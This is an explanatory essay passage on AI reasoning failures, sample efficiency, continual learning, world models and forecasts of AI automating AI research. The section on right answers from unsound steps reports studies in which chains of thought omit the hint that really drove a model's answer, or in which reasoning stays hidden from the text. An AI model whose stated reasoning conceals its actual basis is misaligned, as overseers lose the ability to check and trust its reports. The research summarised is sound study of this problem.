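Both objections are right, but they don't explain the whole collapse. If a move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. But the models were already failing at ten discs, where the list takes only about 10,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The program that solves the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so writing it shows recall more than reasoning.

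The simplest explanation for the remaining failures is that small errors add up over a long list of moves. Few people could write out all 1,023 moves for a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake either, although someone with real discs can see the current position and is less likely to lose track. Both people and models can avoid the problem by writing a program to generate the moves.

The models in Apple's study are now well over a year old. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the confusion when AI systems won olympiad gold soon after Apple reported their "complete accuracy collapse". The closest comparison from 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, whose games can take hundreds of moves. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of the semi-private games when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The task differs from Apple's because the game shows the new position after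 each move, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general inability to carry out long plans.

### Old information that gets in the way

People sometimes walk to where they parked yesterday instead of where they parked today. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that earlier information disrupts memory of later information. In 2025 Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun tested language models for it. They gave a model a long series of updates, as if a shop kept changing its prices: apples £2, pears £3, apples £2.40, pears £2.80. Then they asked for the latest value of each item.

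The right answers were near the end of the text, and a person with a pencil could find them by crossing out the old values. But the models' accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Most wrong answers were old values, and telling models to ignore the earlier updates helped little. Song and colleagues report that old values interfere much more with language models' answers than with people's.

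In 2026, Golikov and colleagues found something similar with mathematics problems. They put several unrelated AIME problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, including the larger ones, did worse on a problem when they had already solved others in the same context. Measurements inside some of these models showed that part of their attention went to the earlier problems and solutions while they worked on the last one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but because of the cost, the researchers gave them at most four problems at a time, a much milder test than hundreds of price changes.

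This is compatible with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where models did far better when they kept their earlier reasoning. Earlier reasoning about a game helps with the next move, while the solution to a geometry problem doesn't help with an unrelated problem about probability. A good reasoner has to keep what is still relevant and drop the rest. Golikov and colleagues suggest clearing the context between steps or giving each step to a separate subagent. For something like a price list, a short program that replaces old values with new ones is enough.

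### A test on which newer models scored lower

The failures described so far have mostly become rarer with newer models, but *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, and its senior author is Hector Zenil of King's College London.

The test treats understanding as compression. The algorithmic complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits of 010101… have low complexity because a short program can repeat "01" half a million times. A random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. Zenil told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that the history of science is basically one of compression, since a good theory replaces many observations with a few rules. Kepler's laws, for example, summarized the planetary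 observations in Brahe's tables.

In the main experiment, each model saw 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and had to give a formula that reproduces each. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ / 10 + δ₃ρ₃ / 100

- ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real formula.
- ρ₂ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the ones.
- ρ₃ is the share for which it copied out the sequence.
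- Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the answers are simpler than the sequences.

A copy is exactly as complex as the original, which makes δ₃ about 0.76. A model that copies every sequence therefore scores about 0.008.

| System | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% lists of positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% real formulas, 14% lists of positions, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% copies | 0.008 |
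| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 100% wrong | 0.000 |
| Method developed by Zenil's group | 100% real formulas | 1.000 |

Zenil argues that developers tune new models for tests designed around people, which makes the models look more intelligent without being so. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) had already reported that new versions occasionally did worse, and quoted Marcus in support.

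There are good reasons to doubt this. GPT-5.2 can certainly copy a short string of digits, and copying a sequence counts as a correct answer. It scored zero with all its answers wrong, perhaps because it tried to find real formulas. If so, models score lower for attempting the harder task. Fifteen models got every sequence wrong, which suggests a shared cause in the prompt or the marking. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used the barest prompt they could, with no examples, to avoid helping the models.

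The measure is also least meaningful for short sequences. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and for a dozen digits the difference between languages can be larger than the sequence itself. If the digits have no pattern, copying them is the best possible description in ordinary notation, but it earns less than a hundredth of the top score. The method with the perfect score in the last row is also the one the test uses to measure complexity, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that it excels by design.

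They left whole-number sequences out of the final score because models did much better on them, probably by recognising famous ones such as the Fibonacci numbers. This was a fair precaution, but it also removed the questions on which models showed some ability. A separate experiment on predicting the next digit tested three programs that specialise in forecasting series of numbers, rather than chatbots, and the best of them predicted 70% of the patterned sequences correctly.

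Nobody gave these 100 sequences to people, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tests. Most adults would probably copy the digits out. The test is therefore little evidence of whether AI reasons better than a typical person. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier. On ARC-AGI-2, which also requires finding a short rule behind examples, newer models have scored much higher. Zenil objects that puzzles like these measure how human a system's answers are, but he told Nautilus that language models can do some very basic abstract reasoning and that learning from data had got further than he expected.

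### Right answers from unsound steps

A correct answer doesn't show that a model solved the problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave seven open reasoning models lists of conditions and asked whether all of them could hold at once. For example, if Ana or Ben must come to dinner, and Ben won't come without Cal, inviting only Ana meets both conditions. Models can score well on such questions by answering "yes" too often, so the test also asked for a solution that a program could check.

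Chains of thought are harder to check because most are in ordinary prose. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* by using artificial school problems for which a program can check every step. They trained very small models, with 124 million weights, on problems that take up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems that take up to 23. On the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps.

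More than half of those invalid solutions had no mistakes in format or arithmetic. In one problem, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A step that adds the manatees instead of the glands therefore gets the right total, and a reader who checked only the sums would miss the error.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged steps but correct answers.

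| Steps in the training examples | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 27.8% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 17.4% |

The models in the last row wrote steps about the wrong problem every time, yet they solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, so they must have found those answers internally. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy fell to about 20%. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because of the kind of arithmetic these problems use. Written steps seem to matter a great deal when a model can't solve the problem in its layers, but little otherwise. Light scrambling did no harm even though no solution passed the strict check, presumably because most of the useful information was still there.

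Large models, too, may do some of the reasoning behind an answer without showing it in the text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* had models produce meaningless filler instead of a chain of thought before answering. On one task, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 61.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the way the test selected answers may have inflated Claude's gain. These results fit the theory that filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel.

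A model's chain of thought can leave out the real reason for its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

People are no better at explaining their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Models therefore don't fall short of typical adults in this respect, but their unsound explanations make it harder to tell a well-reasoned conclusion from a lucky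 one.

One might expect RLVR to fix this, since a model that relies on sound steps should be right more often. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 tasks, mainly with a model of 3 billion weights. They cut its chain of thought short after each token, made it answer at once, and measured how much the cut changed its confidence in its final answer:

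importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If the model assigns its final answer a 95% probability both before and after the reasoning, the importance is close to zero, meaning the written reasoning made no difference.

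Training improved accuracy, but the reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks. Yu and colleagues also checked whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, and this became harder on 17 tasks. On a task about rearranging tables of numbers, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When they trained the model to answer such tasks directly, it did about as well, so it had not needed the reasoning.

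Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model wrote out the equations of lines and calculated where they cross, and its answers depended on those steps. Puduppully and colleagues likewise found, in even smaller models, that the written steps matter most on problems a model can't solve without them.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies: fine-tuning the model on a small number of good worked solutions before RLVR, and rewarding it both for correct answers and for reasoning that affects the answer and that another model can follow. With this combined reward, the model was as accurate as with ordinary RLVR, and its written reasoning was much more closely tied to its answers.

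## Learning from little experience and after training ends

Developers have removed many of these errors with more training, but that training takes far more text and practice than any person gets. Critics say that current models lack two abilities that people have. Sample efficiency is the ability to learn a skill from little data or experience, and continual learning is the ability to keep learning on the job. A released model doesn't keep learning, because its weights stay fixed after training ends.

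### How much people and machines need

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated how many words people hear and read. The table's figure for current models comes from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
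| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| Twenty-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3, from 2020 | 500 billion |
| Leading models in 2026 | Tens to hundreds of trillions |

Even 10 trillion tokens is about 25,000 times as much language as the well-read twenty-year-old has met.

The gap in driving is also large. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a teenager with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager drives 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far, even without the simulated miles. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of Waymo's miles are paid trips it didn't need for learning to drive, and the teenager has spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Patel counts those years as training and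 still finds a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times.

Frank suggests three explanations for the gap in language. Evolution may have prepared the brain, children also see and touch what they hear about, and adults adapt their speech to the child. Patel doubts the first two. He doubts the first because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, too small to store the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. He doubts the second because people born blind or deaf miss a great deal of sensory information without being less intelligent.

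The genome argument shows that evolution can't have supplied a large store of facts, but a short genome could still specify a very good way of learning. Prior knowledge also matters a lot. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that its ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn one.

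Models still need a lot of practice after pretraining, which prior knowledge doesn't explain. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have. The model may then attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

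Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that size alone will close the gap. Hoffmann's scaling law suggests otherwise. For Chinchilla, limited size adds 0.083 to the loss and limited text adds 0.163. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so it could reach the same total with less text:

410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.083 + 0.163, which gives D ≈ 320 billion tokens

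That is only about a quarter of the 1.4 trillion tokens Chinchilla used. Patel estimates a maximum saving of about tenfold for a model with the best balance of size and text. Either way, the model would need hundreds of times more language than a person. But nobody has tested the formula on models anywhere near infinite size, and it describes only one way of training.

Other ways of training can do much better on some tests. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train models on about as many words as a child hears, up to 100 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning.

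### Learning that lasts and learning that doesn't

A model can learn from the text in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user shows a model three sentences in an invented notation, it can often write a fourth. The model loses what it learned when that text is no longer in its input. Further training changes the weights, so the model can use what it learned in every later conversation.

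In-context learning is closer to what people mean by reasoning, because the model has to infer a rule from a few observations. It is also where the gap between AI and people has narrowed most. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the winning entry took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. GPT-6 Astra later needed fewer actions than typical successful human players on nearly every level of the finished benchmark.

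Patel complains in an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that a trained model doesn't keep what it learns during a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote them, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost this sense of his style when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions, a method that would teach no one to play, however good the instructions were.

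Saved notes partly solve the problem of learning after training ends. They work well when someone can put the lesson into words, as in the ARC games, and less well for taste or physical skill. Patel also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement because the summary of earlier work left out the reason for the change.

### Why new training erases old skills

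A model could keep learning if it were trained on its daily work, but training on something new can damage old skills, because a neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, which are both 5. An old skill works when a + b = 10, and a new skill works when a = 8. Training on the new skill raises a to 8 and leaves b at 5. The sum is now 13, so the old skill fails. Weights of 8 and 2 would work for both skills, but training on the new examples doesn't change b because the new skill depends only on a.

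Mixing in old examples, a method called replay, would solve this small problem. It gets expensive when the old skills come from trillions of tokens. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind instead added a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, Fᵢ measures how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty would leave a between 5 and 8, so the model would partly learn the new skill and partly forget the old one.

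Methods from 2025 and 2026 do better, at least in small experiments:

- Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model a large set of memory slots and updated only those that new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on older trivia questions fell by 11%, against 89% when they updated all the weights.
- Adam Zweiger and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. They rewarded notes that led to better answers. Accuracy on questions about the passage, which the model could no longer see, was 47.0%, against 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Repeated updates still damaged what the model had learned earlier.
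- Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the model that could see a worked example to teach a copy that couldn't. One model learned several skills in turn this way without losing the earlier ones.

The last method is promising because it lets a model keep what it learns in context. But learning a handful of skills is very different from learning over years in a job, and these models were much smaller than the leading ones.

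An employee also has to know what is worth learning. In a reply to Patel's essay in Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that people improve at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning could work similarly, but that current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. On this view, the difference between models and people is one of degree.

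### Predicting the world instead of the next word

LeCun wants to replace the design itself with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Transformer describes JEPA as a system that discards unnecessary detail and predicts only the gist of what comes next. In a video of a park, it should predict where a ball will go without predicting every blade of grass.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small version with two parts. An encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. A predictor takes z and an action, a, and predicts the list for the next frame. Training reduces the error

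‖predictor(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder could make every prediction correct by turning every frame into the same list, but the model would then have learned nothing. Maes and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the loss that forces the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions inside the model, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, looks again and makes a new plan. Such a system is called a world model because it predicts the effects of actions.

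The best-known test on real robots is of Meta's model V-JEPA 2. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on over a million hours of internet video, then on under 62 hours of video from a robot arm. They tested it in two labs that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab, and compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
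|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 learned a new skill from 62 hours of practice, close to the teenager's 50, but both had far more experience beforehand. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, and V-JEPA 2 had been trained on more than ten times as many hours of video.

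For the last two tasks, Assran and colleagues also helped the robot plan by giving it pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. This may be why it placed cups more reliably than it grasped them. They chose the camera position by trial and error. The model's predictions got worse further into the future, and the number of possible plans grew exponentially.

Later work has mostly made these systems more stable and reduced the computing they need. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights, trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, and produces large prediction errors on physically impossible events. *LeWAM* (2026) adds a part that proposes likely actions, so the system has fewer plans to search. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that predicting the gist is better for planning than predicting pixels, but notes that only theory and toy experiments support a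 version that can represent several possible futures.

These experiments tested physical planning, not arguments, proofs or judgements about people. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes that the same approach will work for abstract goals such as entering a new market. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos.

### Learning from experience

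Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from the results of their actions. Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurements of the world rather than a person's opinion of its answer. For example, a health assistant could track a user's sleep and heart rate over many months and learn which advice had helped.

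The strongest evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games and surpassed every human player. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Crouse connects with the proposal, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These systems show that experience can produce excellent reasoning when there is a reliable reward, but nobody has shown the same for an agent that learns from daily life.

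Experience is also a slow teacher. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that the longest chains of thought may therefore yield less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. A health assistant that waits months for a result would learn even less per token, unless it also learned from smaller signals along the way.

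World models could help AI learn from less real experience, because a model can learn by checking its prediction of each frame, and an agent can practise inside the model. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained a system called Dreamer 4 on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It learned to find diamonds, which takes thousands of steps, without practising in the real game. This greatly reduced the real experience it needed, but the system has learned only Minecraft.

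### Neural networks joined to symbolic logic

A third group of researchers wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. One example is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. A logic program derives everything that follows from the facts of a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line, and the program tries again.

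For example, suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The model might add a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This creates two smaller triangles whose three sides match, so the program can finish the proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10.

Rules can also make learning very efficient. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues built a program that represents a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out another drawing of it from 20 choices with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people. But the researchers had built in the knowledge that people draw characters with strokes, and someone would have to supply similar knowledge for every new subject.

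Sutton's bitter lesson predicts this weakness. The Google DeepMind model that reached olympiad gold in 2025 worked in ordinary language, without a logic program. But the 2026 proofs that a model writes and Lean checks also combine a neural network with formal logic. Models that write programs to plan a route do the same. This combination has succeeded mainly as a tool for language models, not as a replacement for them. It has shown exact reasoning where the rules are known, but not on questions where people disagree about which facts matter.

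### Whether the gap matters

Scaled-up language models may not need to learn as efficiently as humans do. It would be impractical for a person to read every public program on the internet before writing one, but a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Patel makes this argument in the data essay and thinks it works for common tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also thinks the difference from human learning probably doesn't matter. He expects in-context learning to fill a place between people's short-term and long-term learning.

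The argument is good for tax returns and routine code, because millions of people do similar work. It is weaker for a new manager who has to learn which of six colleagues exaggerates, because nobody can collect data on those colleagues in advance. Even then, a long context may be enough if the model identifies and retains the important information.

Inefficient training makes an AI more expensive to build but mostly doesn't make its reasoning worse. If two reasoners reach equally sound conclusions on new problems, they reason equally well even if one of them read 25,000 times as much. Failing to learn from experience after training ends is more serious, because a reasoner that forgets what it learned from a mistake may repeat it.

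### Patel's change of mind

In June 2025 Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He also thought that if AI progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

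In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now argues that models could discover a more efficient way of learning, even though their own sample efficiency is poor. His reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are now good at, because researchers can quickly measure whether an idea lowers the loss or makes training cheaper.

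He also cites signs that this has begun. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

These figures are evidence of faster research, but a doubling is far less than the several years of progress in one year that Patel expects. Cindy Wu, a critic he answers, objects that most of the work is choosing a measure that can't be gamed. The measures Patel suggests include how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Those are good tests of learning, though the second kind would be slow and expensive to repeat for every new idea.

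Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, puts that chance above 50% and expects inefficient learning to "melt away" as research accelerates.

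Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, since AI could surpass every expert years before it does every job. They mainly disagree about what happens when AI improves AI research while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil doubts that the evidence shows each improvement leading to the next for long enough to produce ten years of progress in six months. His doubt is reasonable, because testing better learning methods may require large experiments, and collecting data about a job may require someone to do the job. Still, he thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
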